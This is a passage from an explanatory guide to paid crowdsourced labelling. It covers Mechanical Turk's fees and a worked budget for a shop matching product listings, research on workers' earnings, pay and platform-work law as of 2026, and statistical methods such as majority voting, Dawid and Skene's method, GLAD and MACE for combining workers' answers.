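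The requester also paid Amazon a fee of 20% of all rewards and bonuses, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*. This adds $667 and brings the shop's bill to $4,000. In *OC-2-KB*, a project that used workers to help build a database on obesity and cancer, 27 HITs with five assignments each, at 50 cents per assignment, cost $67.50 in rewards and $13.50 in fees.

Two other rules could raise Amazon's percentage. Amazon charged at least one cent per assignment, which meant a 100% fee on a one-cent reward. This minimum raised the fee only on rewards below 5 cents. HITs with ten or more assignments carried a further fee of 20% of the reward. For the shop, nine answers per pair would cost $7,200 and ten would cost $9,333. The tenth answer would add $2,133, compared with $800 without the surcharge.

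Amazon introduced the surcharge in 2015, when it also raised the basic fee from 10% to 20%. It told requesters that HITs with ten or more assignments were mostly surveys and made up less than 0.3% of the total, according to *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees* (2015), from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Psychologists were among those who paid most, because a survey usually needs many answers to a single HIT. SPSP's *MTurk and Alternatives* quotes a researcher whose Stanford laboratory had written a click-by-click guide to avoiding the surcharge. A requester could avoid it by posting the same survey several times with at most nine assignments each, but then had to stop people from answering more than one copy.

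Requesters who used other companies' tools paid those companies too. CloudResearch charged requesters a fee equal to 20% of participants' pay for its Mechanical Turk toolkit, which would add $667 to the shop's bill.

### Ten unpaid seconds

The $12 wage covers only the time a worker spends judging pairs. Workers also spend time looking for tasks, reading instructions, waiting for pages to load and starting tasks they can't finish. If this takes 10 seconds for every 20 seconds of judging, the worker earns 6⅔ cents in 30 seconds, or $8 an hour. To pay $12 an hour for all of that time, the shop has to pay 10 cents an answer. This raises its bill from $4,000 to $6,000, including the fee.

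The shop can reduce the unpaid time instead. If it posts all its pairs together, workers need to find the task and read the instructions only once. A preview with a few hard examples lets them decide before starting whether they want the work.

### The requester's own costs

The shop's staff have to write the form, read comments from the pilot, look at pairs on which workers split three to two, and answer complaints. The table gives a possible budget in which an employee costs $40 an hour. The hours are assumptions that a requester should replace with its own estimates.

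| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 50,000 answers at 10 cents | $5,000 |
| Marketplace fee | 20% | $1,000 |
| Gold questions | One question in ten, or 5,556 extra answers, with fee | $667 |
| Pilot | 50 pairs with five answers each, with fee | $30 |
| Writing and testing the form | 20 hours | $800 |
| Checking close votes | 1,000 pairs at one minute each | $667 |
| Messages and disputed rejections | 5 hours | $200 |
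| **Total** | | **$8,364** |

The full cost is more than twice the first estimate of $4,000, and comes to about 84 cents a pair.

The same employee could judge every pair once in about 56 hours for $2,222, or about $40 an hour. Five workers at $12 an hour cost $60 for each hour that one employee would need, before any fee. At that wage, the shop gets speed and five independent opinions but saves no money. (It may not need five answers for every pair; see "Combining several workers' answers".) The low cost of much crowd work depended on low wages. At $2 an hour, five workers would cost $10 for each hour of the employee's time.

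### What workers earned

The most detailed evidence on wages comes from Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. They analysed 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 workers did between September 2014 and January 2017. The workers had installed a browser plugin that recorded when they accepted each task, when they submitted or abandoned it, and what it paid.

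Even with these records, Hara and colleagues had to decide what counted as working time. Workers often accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, then did them one by one. Adding up the time from accepting to submitting each task counts some minutes more than once and leaves out the gaps between tasks. The researchers therefore calculated the wage in three ways.

| Working time | Median worker, per hour | Average worker, per hour |
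|---|---|---|
| Each task from acceptance to submission or return, added up | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| The same, but with overlapping minutes counted once | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Overlapping minutes counted once, plus gaps of under a minute between tasks | $1.99 | $3.32 |

By the first method, 111 workers, about 4%, earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. All three methods count time spent on returned tasks, which paid nothing. The paper's introduction gives a median of $3.18 without unpaid work, but that figure is for groups of overlapping tasks, so it isn't comparable with the $1.77 for workers.

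The median worker may not be typical of the people who did most of the work. Half the workers in the sample did fewer than 130 tasks, and the median worker earned $11.90 in total, while one person did more than 107,000 tasks. But frequent workers' wages were low too. Dividing total earnings by total hours gives more weight to people who worked longer, and the result is still only about $2.50 an hour with short gaps included.

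It's less clear how much of the time was unpaid. Workers returned about 13% of tasks, and these account for 45,778 recorded hours, compared with 98,202 hours for submitted tasks. Adding 4,603 hours of short gaps gives about ten unpaid seconds for every 20 paid ones, as in the shop's budget. But returned tasks lasted more than six minutes on average, with a median of only 28 seconds, so a minority of very long ones accounted for most of the hours. Workers had probably reserved some of these and left them open while doing something else. If every returned task had taken 28 seconds, returned tasks would have totalled only about 3,500 hours. On the other hand, the gaps exclude any search for work that lasted longer than a minute.

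Workers lost much less time to rejections. Requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded, and workers had spent 240 hours on those tasks. An average across all workers would obscure a mass rejection that affected a few people, and the 240 hours don't include work that a lower approval rate later kept workers from doing. Hara and colleagues noted that workers may also have returned doubtful tasks to avoid a rejection.

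The sample may also underrepresent experienced workers, because installing the plugin was voluntary and they may have seen no need for it. The researchers did not know where the workers lived, so they could not compare wages with local living costs. But a survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, produced a similar result. *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports on two rounds of the survey, in 2015 and 2017. The second reached about 2,350 workers on five platforms, including Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific. They earned an average of $4.43 per hour of paid work, but spent about 20 minutes on unpaid activities for each paid hour. Counting that time, their average was $3.29 an hour and their median was $2.16. With 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour, the shop's $12 would become $9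 instead of $8.

Wages also varied widely between tasks. Hara and colleagues found a median of $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but requesters who posted large amounts of low-paid work brought down workers' earnings. One requester posted more than 400,000 of the recorded tasks.

A platform can limit this variation by setting a minimum rate. Soon after Amazon raised its fees in 2015, a researcher quoted by SPSP reported that Prolific required requesters to pay at least £5 an hour (about $7.60 at the time). On Mechanical Turk, workers had to find out which requesters paid well.

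### Whether higher pay buys better answers

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) had workers put sets of traffic photos in chronological order. Beyond a basic payment, some workers received nothing per set, while others received 1, 5 or 10 cents. Workers who were paid more per set completed more sets but did not order the photos more accurately.

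Mason and Watts explained this by what workers thought their effort was worth. People who received 1 cent thought about 5 cents would be fair, those who received 5 cents suggested about 8, and those who received 10 cents suggested about 13. Workers at each pay level felt somewhat underpaid, so higher pay gave them no new reason to be careful.

The method of payment mattered more. In a second experiment, workers looked for hidden words in a grid of letters. Those paid only for completing a whole puzzle did better work, for less money, than those paid for each word. Someone paid by the word can find the easy ones and move on, much as a worker on Soylent could correct one obvious spelling mistake and stop.

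Paying more can improve work if the extra pay depends on quality. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that offered randomly chosen workers a bonus for accurate answers. Bonuses improved proofreading but not the transcription of handwriting. The paper concludes that a bonus helps if extra effort produces better answers. A proofreader may find another mistake by rereading an article, but more time may not help someone who can't make out a handwritten word within a few seconds. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice, though the exact accuracy required to earn it mattered less.

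They also found signs that ordinary payments already worked partly like bonuses, because workers believed requesters would reject very bad answers. This may help explain why adding a bonus sometimes had little effect.

Matching listings probably falls between proofreading and handwriting. Someone who looks twice is more likely to notice that one phone has 16GB of storage and the other 32GB, but effort won't help if a listing omits the storage size. The shop can check whether workers who took longer in its pilot got more gold questions right. If they did, it could offer a bonus on half of the next batch and see whether accuracy improves. Amazon also charged its fee on bonuses, with the same one-cent minimum, so one large bonus cost less in fees than many tiny ones.

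The experiments tested whether money changes how carefully people work on a task they have already accepted. They did not examine what a fair wage is or what happens when badly paid workers leave the platform for good, so they are not an argument for low pay.

### Why pay stayed low

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether requesters who pay badly lose workers to the thousands of others competing for them. *Monopsony* is a buyer's power to hold down the price. The paper estimated the *elasticity of labour supply*, the percentage by which the amount of work people offer to do rises when pay rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market, this elasticity would be enormous, because a requester who paid slightly less than the others would lose all its workers.

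Researchers estimated in two ways how much the supply of work on Mechanical Turk responds to pay. They first compared how quickly workers finished similar tasks with different rewards across a large number of task listings, using machine learning to adjust for differences between the tasks. Listings alone can mislead because requesters may pay more for unpleasant work, so they also reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work.

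Economic theory gives the wage that would then earn a requester the most. If an answer is worth *v* to the requester and the elasticity is *e*, the best price is

*v* × *e* / (1 + *e*)

With an elasticity of 0.1, the best payment for the requester is one-eleventh of *v*, or 6 cents for an answer they value at 66 cents. The formula measures how much power requesters had over pay, but it doesn't prove that they used all of it. Few requesters know what an answer is worth to them, and many probably copied the pay for similar tasks.

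Such a low elasticity can be consistent with Mason and Watts's finding that people did more work for higher pay. If the elasticity stays at 0.1, raising pay tenfold increases the amount of work by about 26%, so a very large raise still has a visible effect. For the shop, going from 6⅔ to 10 cents an answer would attract only about 4% more work. It would therefore be paying the extra $2,000 mainly to treat its workers fairly, and could not expect to get its answers much faster.

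Workers' lack of information may explain some of this power. The site displayed the reward for a task but not the hourly wage, which also depends on how long the task takes. Hara and colleagues found that rewards explained only 18% of the variation in hourly wages between groups of tasks, after transforming both for a statistical model. A worker who left a bad requester could not easily tell whether the next was better.

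### Turkopticon and the workers' case

Turkopticon supplied some of that information by letting workers rate requesters. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created it in 2008 as a student project. It grew into an organisation run by workers and collected more than half a million reviews. Krista Pawloski, one of its lead organisers, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (2026) that in its last few years the group helped more than 1,000 workers to fix mistaken suspensions.

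Pawloski started on Mechanical Turk during maternity leave in 2008, adding keywords to photographs, and later worked there full time. She recalls requesters who hid behind pseudonyms, understated how long a task would take, or refused to pay and faced no consequences. An hourly wage also does not reflect how distressing some jobs were. Workers who moderated videos saw hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings.

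Kauffman (2026), who organised with Turkopticon from 2020, makes a similar case in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. She lists mass rejections of finished work, suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address, such as members of one household. Workers had little warning of the closure. News broke on 25 August 2026, Amazon sent an email two days later, and the site closed on 30 September. Amazon paid for completed work that requesters had approved, and automatically approved anything still waiting on 30 October.

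The main defence of the marketplace is that nobody had to use it. Amazon Mechanical Turk offered workers thousands of tasks to do "whenever it's convenient", with no shifts or interview. Someone who accepts a task for 5 cents presumably prefers it to the alternatives, and requiring higher pay might lead requesters to buy fewer answers or use software instead. Many people treated the work as a way to earn a little extra. The median worker in Hara and colleagues' sample had only about six hours of recorded work.

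Kauffman answers from her own experience. Because of an illness, she needed to work from home in 2015, when few employers offered that, and she writes that she had "no meaningful choice". Her account can't establish how many others were in the same position, but it shows why the average worker's income doesn't settle the matter, because a marketplace can be a hobby for most of its members and still be a livelihood for those who do much of the work.

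The defence is strongest against the claim that workers would have been better off without the platform, and both Kauffman and Pawloski describe its closure as a loss. It does less to justify the prices. Dube and colleagues' estimate implies that requesters could pay far less than an answer was worth to them and still find willing workers, so a worker's consent doesn't show that the price was fair. Amazon could also have kept hours flexible while having an independent person review disputed rejections, instead of letting the requester alone decide whether to pay.

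### The law in December 2026

Mechanical Turk treated its workers as independent contractors, and self-employed people are generally not entitled to a minimum wage. Two new sets of rules address this problem for platform work, most of which is delivery and driving, and both also cover online work.

The first is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which entered into force on 1 December 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2831*). Simet and Bacciarelli summarise its main rules in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must also consult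 workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private way to communicate with each other. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, even if the platform is based elsewhere.

Most EU governments missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries with laws in place on 1 December: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries tagged in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine the other 23. Until those countries pass the required laws, workers there generally can't use the Directive against a private company, because a directive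 binds governments.

The presumption of employment may also do little for micro-task workers. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* argues that the presumption lost its central place during the negotiations. On a marketplace like Mechanical Turk, workers choose their tasks and hours, and each requester sets the price and judges the result. The platform controls access to accounts and the records used to determine who may see which tasks. National courts will have to decide whether that is enough control to make a worker an employee, and who the employer would be.

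The second set of rules is an international treaty. On 12 June 2026, the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, its first on platform work, by 406 votes to 8. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, report that the United States voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it. The text, ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), deals with pay mainly in these articles:

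| Article | What a country that ratifies it must do |
|---|---|
| 10(1) | Ensure that all platform workers receive the money due to them on time and in full |
| 10(2) | Ensure that those who are employees earn at least any minimum wage that applies |
| 10(3) | Consider extending that protection to the self-employed |
| 15 | Give workers access to an explanation or review of certain automated decisions, including those that withhold money due |
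| 21 | Ensure easy access to a fair way of settling disputes |

In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), a law professor who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, considers Article 10(3) a clear advance because it brings the pay of self-employed platform workers within wage policy. But Article 10(3) only obliges governments to consider the question, so it does not guarantee self-employed workers any particular wage.

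The protection against unpaid rejections also has gaps. Article 15 applies to decisions that an automated system generates, so it may not apply when a requester rejects 20 answers by hand. Article 10(1) protects money that is "due" under the law or a contract, but a platform's contract may provide that nothing is due for rejected work. Article 21 may be more useful to a worker in that position.

Whether workers must be paid for time spent searching and waiting also remains unsettled. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, legal director of an international federation of transport unions, acknowledges that the Convention does not directly address waiting time. He argues that older ILO conventions already entitle employees to pay for time at an employer's disposal. Even if governments accept that argument, it would be hard to apply to someone who spends ten seconds choosing between tasks from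 several requesters.

The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect twelve months after the first two ratify, so it cannot be in force before the middle of 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still urging their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. For now, a requester outside the few countries with new laws can usually choose what to pay self-employed workers, subject to the platform's minimum.

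## Combining several workers' answers

When workers disagree, a requester needs a rule that combines their answers into one. The rules range from counting votes to statistical models that estimate how often each worker is wrong. They all depend on the question having one right answer, so they don't suit questions of taste (see "Auditing crowd labels used to train and test AI").

### How much a majority vote helps

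Suppose each worker is right on 70% of the shop's pairs, and workers make their mistakes independently. The majority of three answers is right if all three workers are right or if exactly two are. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that two particular workers are right and the third is wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 14.7%. Any of the three could be the wrong one, so the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 14.7%, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

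With five answers, the chances of five, four and three right answers are 16.8%, 36.0% and 30.9%, which add up to 83.7%. For any odd number of workers *n* who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with a probability equal to the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* workers are right.

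| Answers per pair | Workers right 60% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 78.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 87.4% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 90.1% | 99.9% |

Adding two more answers per pair helps less each time. At 6⅔ cents an answer plus the 20% fee, going from three answers to five costs the shop $1,600 for its 10,000 pairs and corrects about 529 labels on balance, at roughly $3 per label. Going from five to seven costs another $1,600 and corrects about 370 more, at $4.32 per label.

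The shop can do better by looking at how the votes split. If each worker is right 70% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right only 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one worker's answer. A four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time and a unanimous one almost 99%. About 4,410 of the 10,000 pairs split three to two. If an employee checked these at a minute each and was always right, this would cost $2,940 and correct about 1,323 labels, or $2.22 per corrected label.

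### When workers share a mistake

These figures depend on workers making different mistakes. Suppose instead that a fifth of the pairs are misleading, perhaps because the storage size appears only at the bottom of one listing. Workers are right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs but 30% of the time on misleading ones. Their average accuracy is still 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

Five votes now give the right answer on 94.2% of ordinary pairs but only 16.3% of misleading ones, so overall accuracy is 78.6% instead of 83.7%. Going from three votes to five corrects about 263 labels, at a cost of about $6 each. Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 votes, then falls back towards 80% as the majority becomes wrong on almost every misleading pair.

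The shop can't detect this by measuring agreement. Two independent workers who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer to 58% of pairs. In the example with misleading pairs, two workers agree on 66%, because they also agree on their mistakes. Workers who paste questions into the same language model could produce the same effect. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collected written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, 32% named high similarity between workers' answers as a sign.

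The shop has to find out what misleads people and change the form, for instance by moving the storage size next to the product's name. Gold questions help with this if they include misleading pairs.

### Giving better workers more weight

If some workers are known to be better than others, counting every vote equally wastes information. Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time says that two listings match, and two workers who are right 60% of the time say they don't. The first worker is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so their vote multiplies the odds of a match by 9. Each of the other two votes multiplies the odds against a match by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and together they multiply them by 2.25. If matches and non-matches are equally common, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the lone worker is right.

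Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each worker's vote gets the weight

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, the 90% worker's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% worker's vote has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six 60% workers to outvote the 90% worker. A worker who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the program counts their "same product" as evidence for "different products". Nitzan and Paroush proved in the early 1980s that a suitably weighted majority is the best possible rule for independent workers.

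An unweighted majority of these three workers would be right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best worker alone. But weights make no difference when workers are of similar quality. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) shows when a simple majority gives the same labels as the best possible rule. With three workers and two equally common answers, this happens whenever no worker's weight exceeds the other two combined. Workers who are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time therefore need no weights, but if the best of them were right 90% of the time, the program should use only that worker's answers.

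The calculation should also include how common each answer is. Suppose only 5% of the shop's pairs match, so the odds of a match are 1 to 19 before anyone votes. If all five workers are right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair, a three-to-two vote for "same product" multiplies those odds by 9. The odds are then 9 to 19, so the majority is probably wrong. A four-to-one vote multiplies the original odds by 729 and makes a match 97% likely. Since a false match deletes a real product page, the shop might require at least four votes before deleting one. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) proposes a method for data in which one answer is rare.

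The shop can estimate each worker's accuracy from gold questions, but a short test gives only a rough figure. If a worker gets 18 out of 20 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) developed ways to calculate such ranges for workers' error rates, and used the ranges to decide whom to remove from a job. The formula also gives infinite weight to any worker with a perfect score, even one who answered only five questions. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which turns five out of five into six out of seven and gives a weight of 1.79.

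### How many workers match an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether combined answers from Mechanical Turk could replace experts' answers. They chose five language tasks that experts or earlier studies had already covered, and collected ten answers to each question. They bought 21,690 answers for $25.82.

| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
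|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in 100 headlines | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar 30 pairs of words are | Correlation of 0.952 with an earlier study | 0.958 for ten people in another study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% right | Experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time |
| Decide which of two events happened first | 94% right | No expert figure for this version |
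| Choose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages | 99.4% right | 98% for the best software |

This paper's often-quoted finding that four non-experts equal one expert comes only from the headline-rating task, and it is an average across seven kinds of rating. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. Even ten workers did not match one expert on fear. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about emotions, which made them easier to match. Ten workers still fell slightly short of the experts' agreement when judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with a clearer right answer.

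In the "president" task, the workers disagreed with the experts on only one passage, by nine votes to one. The passage was about the president of Egypt, whom the experts had mistakenly classed as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also tried weighting votes, using separate estimates of how often each worker was right when the true answer was yes and when it was no. Across groups of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the order of events. However, they estimated the weights from 95% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 5%, rotating which questions were held out. A requester who already had correct answers to 95% of the questions would have little need for workers, and weights estimated from 20 gold questions would be much less precise.

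### Estimating accuracy without known answers

If the shop knew the right answers, it could count each worker's mistakes, and if it knew how often each worker was wrong, it could work out the most likely answers. It knows neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several doctors might assess the same patient and nobody knew the truth. Their method switches between the two calculations:

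1. Label every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true. Work out how common each label is, and make an *error table* for each worker that shows how often they gave each answer to each kind of item.
3. Use the error tables to calculate how likely each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an item that is 60% likely to be a match as 0.6 of a match, until the numbers stop changing.

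Suppose three workers, A, B and C, judge ten pairs.

| Pairs | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 4 to 6 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| 7 to 9 | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| 10 | Different | Same | Same | Same |

By majority vote, four pairs are the same and six are different. If those labels are right, A recognised three of the four matches and all six non-matches. B and C recognised all four matches, but each also pressed "same" on three of the six non-matches.

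For pair 10, A said "different" and the others said "same". The program multiplies how common each label is by the chance that each worker would have given the answer they did:

- If the pair is the same: 0.4 × ¼ × 1 × 1 = 0.10
- If the pair is different: 0.6 × 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.15

The chance that the pair is different is therefore 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15), or 60%, although the majority said "same". The other nine labels don't change. In the next round, pair 10 counts as 0.4 of a match and 0.6 of a non-match. This makes A look more accurate and the other two slightly less so, and the chance that the pair is different rises to 83%. Further rounds raise it to 93%, then 97%, and eventually almost 100%.

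It is sensible to discount the agreement between B and C, because both press "same" so readily. But A might have missed a match, and ten pairs can't rule that out, so the method gives its answer far too high a probability. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, found the same overconfidence in Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery. A calculation based on the single best set of error tables gave one patient's category a probability of 98%. Averaging over many plausible sets of tables lowered it to 62%, and they recommend averaging for this reason.

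An error table holds more information than a single accuracy score. In another of their examples, five dentists looked for decay in dental X-rays. The model estimated that one dentist recognised 99% of healthy teeth but only 41% of decayed ones, while another recognised 69% of healthy teeth and 91% of decayed ones. A report of decay from the first dentist is therefore strong evidence, but a report of a healthy tooth is weak evidence. The shop's workers may differ in the same way if some press "same product" whenever the titles look alike.

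### Difficult items and careless workers

Dawid and Skene's method treats every pair of a given kind as equally difficult. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that estimates the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each worker. The chance that a worker is right is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*ab*))

where *a* is the worker's ability and *b* is how easy the item is. A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but 62% of the time if the easiness is 0.25. GLAD can therefore avoid marking down a good worker for a mistake on a very hard item.

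In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. (The paper describes 25 good workers for every bad one, but these error rates only make sense if the ratio was reversed.) In a test on Mechanical Turk, 20 workers judged whether smiles in 160 photos showed real enjoyment. GLAD agreed with experts on 125 of the photos and majority voting on 115, which is a useful gain, though a difference of ten photos is not much evidence.

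GLAD would not solve the misleading pairs, however. In its formula, a good worker's accuracy falls towards 50% as an item gets harder but never below it, so the model can't represent a pair that most good workers get wrong.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model that concentrates on workers who don't try. The model, MACE, assumes that for each question a worker either gives the right answer or ignores the question and answers by habit, such as always clicking the first button. It estimates how often each worker ignores the question and which buttons they favour when they do. The assumption is false, because honest workers also make mistakes, but it leaves the model with fewer numbers to estimate.

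Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of the tasks from Snow and colleagues. MACE was right on 93% of the sentence pairs, compared with 90% for majority voting, and on 94% of the event pairs, compared with 93%. Both methods got 99% on the meaning of "president", where almost every worker was right. MACE also shows which answers are doubtful. Leaving out the least certain tenth of items raised its accuracy to 95% on the sentence pairs and 97% on the event pairs. The shop could send its doubtful pairs to an employee.

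### When the models go wrong

These models need enough answers from each worker. If someone has judged four pairs, of which one was a match, half of their error table is estimated from one answer. This is common because many workers do only a few tasks. One remedy is to start with the typical error table for every worker and adjust it only as that worker's own answers accumulate. Pullin and colleagues report that this generally improved predictions.

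A group of workers who copy each other is a more serious problem. Suppose three of the five accounts that judge every pair belong to one person, who is right 60% of the time, and the other two belong to careful workers who are right 90% of the time. The three accounts always agree, so they decide every vote. Dawid and Skene's method starts from those votes and estimates the three accounts' accuracy at 100%. A careful worker agrees with them when both are right (0.9 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.4), so the method estimates the careful worker's accuracy at 58%. More answers from the same accounts would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

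Workers who honestly misread the instructions in the same way have the same effect. Gold questions can reveal the problem because their answers come from outside the group. The shop can also hold the labels of the gold pairs constant in the model, as Whitehill and colleagues suggest, so that workers' votes can't change them.

### Recent comparisons

Researchers still compare new methods with older ones. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares its method with majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, GLAD and MACE. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) extended Dawid and Skene's model so that items can differ in difficulty, in how well they separate good workers from bad ones, and in how easily workers can guess the answer.

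How much a better rule helps depends on the data. In a case close to the shop's, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated workers sorting retail products into categories, combined their votes in different ways, and trained software on the resulting labels. With three, five or seven votes per product, software trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher (out of 100) than software trained on majority-vote labels. Simple weights based on reliability made no clear difference until there were seven votes. For a cruder type of software, the choice of rule changed the score by less than a point. The simulated workers were independent of one another, which favours the statistical models.

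*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends majority voting for combining labels from 11 language models. It cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat two more complex methods, Dawid and Skene's and GLAD, when there were 10 to 20 fairly good labellers. The complex methods did worse because they fitted chance patterns as if they were real differences between labellers.

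Majority voting is a reasonable start for the shop. The shop should keep each worker's answers so that it can run the other methods later at almost no cost. The free software library crowd-kit includes several of them. If Dawid and Skene's method scores clearly better than majority voting on gold pairs, the shop can use it. Otherwise, the pairs on which the two methods disagree are good ones for an employee to check.

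### Buying answers only where they are needed

Buying five answers for every pair wastes money on the easy ones. If the first three workers agree, the last two can't change the result. The shop can instead ask one worker at a time and stop as soon as either answer has three votes. This gives the same labels as asking all five, but if each worker is right 70% of the time, it needs an average of 3.9 answers per pair.

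Collecting answers only until one leads by a set number of votes can save more. Meyerson and colleagues used this rule for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Rule | Average answers per pair | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask five workers | 5 | 83.7% |
| Stop when one answer has three votes | 3.9 | 83.7% |
| Stop when one answer is two votes ahead | 3.4 | 84.5% |
| Always ask 11 workers | 11 | 92.2% |
| Stop when one answer is three votes ahead | 6.4 | 92.7% |

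Stopping at a lead of two would cost the shop about $2,760 instead of $4,000, with slightly better results. The job takes longer, though, because the program has to wait for some answers to check whether more are needed. A pair on which workers are evenly divided takes nine answers on average to reach a lead of three, and may take many more. The shop should therefore set a maximum and give unresolved pairs to an employee. The rule also does not help with misleading pairs, just as voting did not help with the hard moves in Checkers Jumping.

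### When to relabel and when to label something new

If the shop wants to train software to match future listings, it doesn't need an answer for every pair. It can buy several answers each for a few pairs or one answer each for many. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied this choice in *Get Another Label?*, which also opens with the example of deciding whether two products are the same. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some at random to imitate workers' mistakes, and trained software on the result.

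When new items cost nothing, the choice between buying more labels for the same items and labelling new ones depended on how noisy the labels were and how many items the software already had. In a test on classifying mushrooms, more labels for the same items worked better when the software started with 100 items and labels were right 60% of the time, while new items worked better when it started with 50 items and labels were right 80% of the time. Software with few examples learns a lot from each new one, but once it has plenty, wrong labels become the main obstacle.

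New items often cost something, since somebody has to find and prepare them. Suppose preparing an item costs three times as much as a label. An item with one label then costs as much as four labels, and an item with five labels costs as much as eight, which is only twice as much. At this price, with labels that were right 60% of the time, majority votes of five beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

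Sheng and colleagues also tested which items to relabel. Choosing those with the most evenly divided votes worked at first, but then the program kept buying labels for a few contested items and never returned to items on which the first few workers had all been wrong. A better measure also accounts for the number of votes. If workers' accuracy on an item is assumed equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% before the vote, the chance that the majority is wrong is 31% after a two-to-one vote and 6% after three matching votes. An item with 600 votes against 400 is almost settled, although its votes are more evenly divided than two to one.

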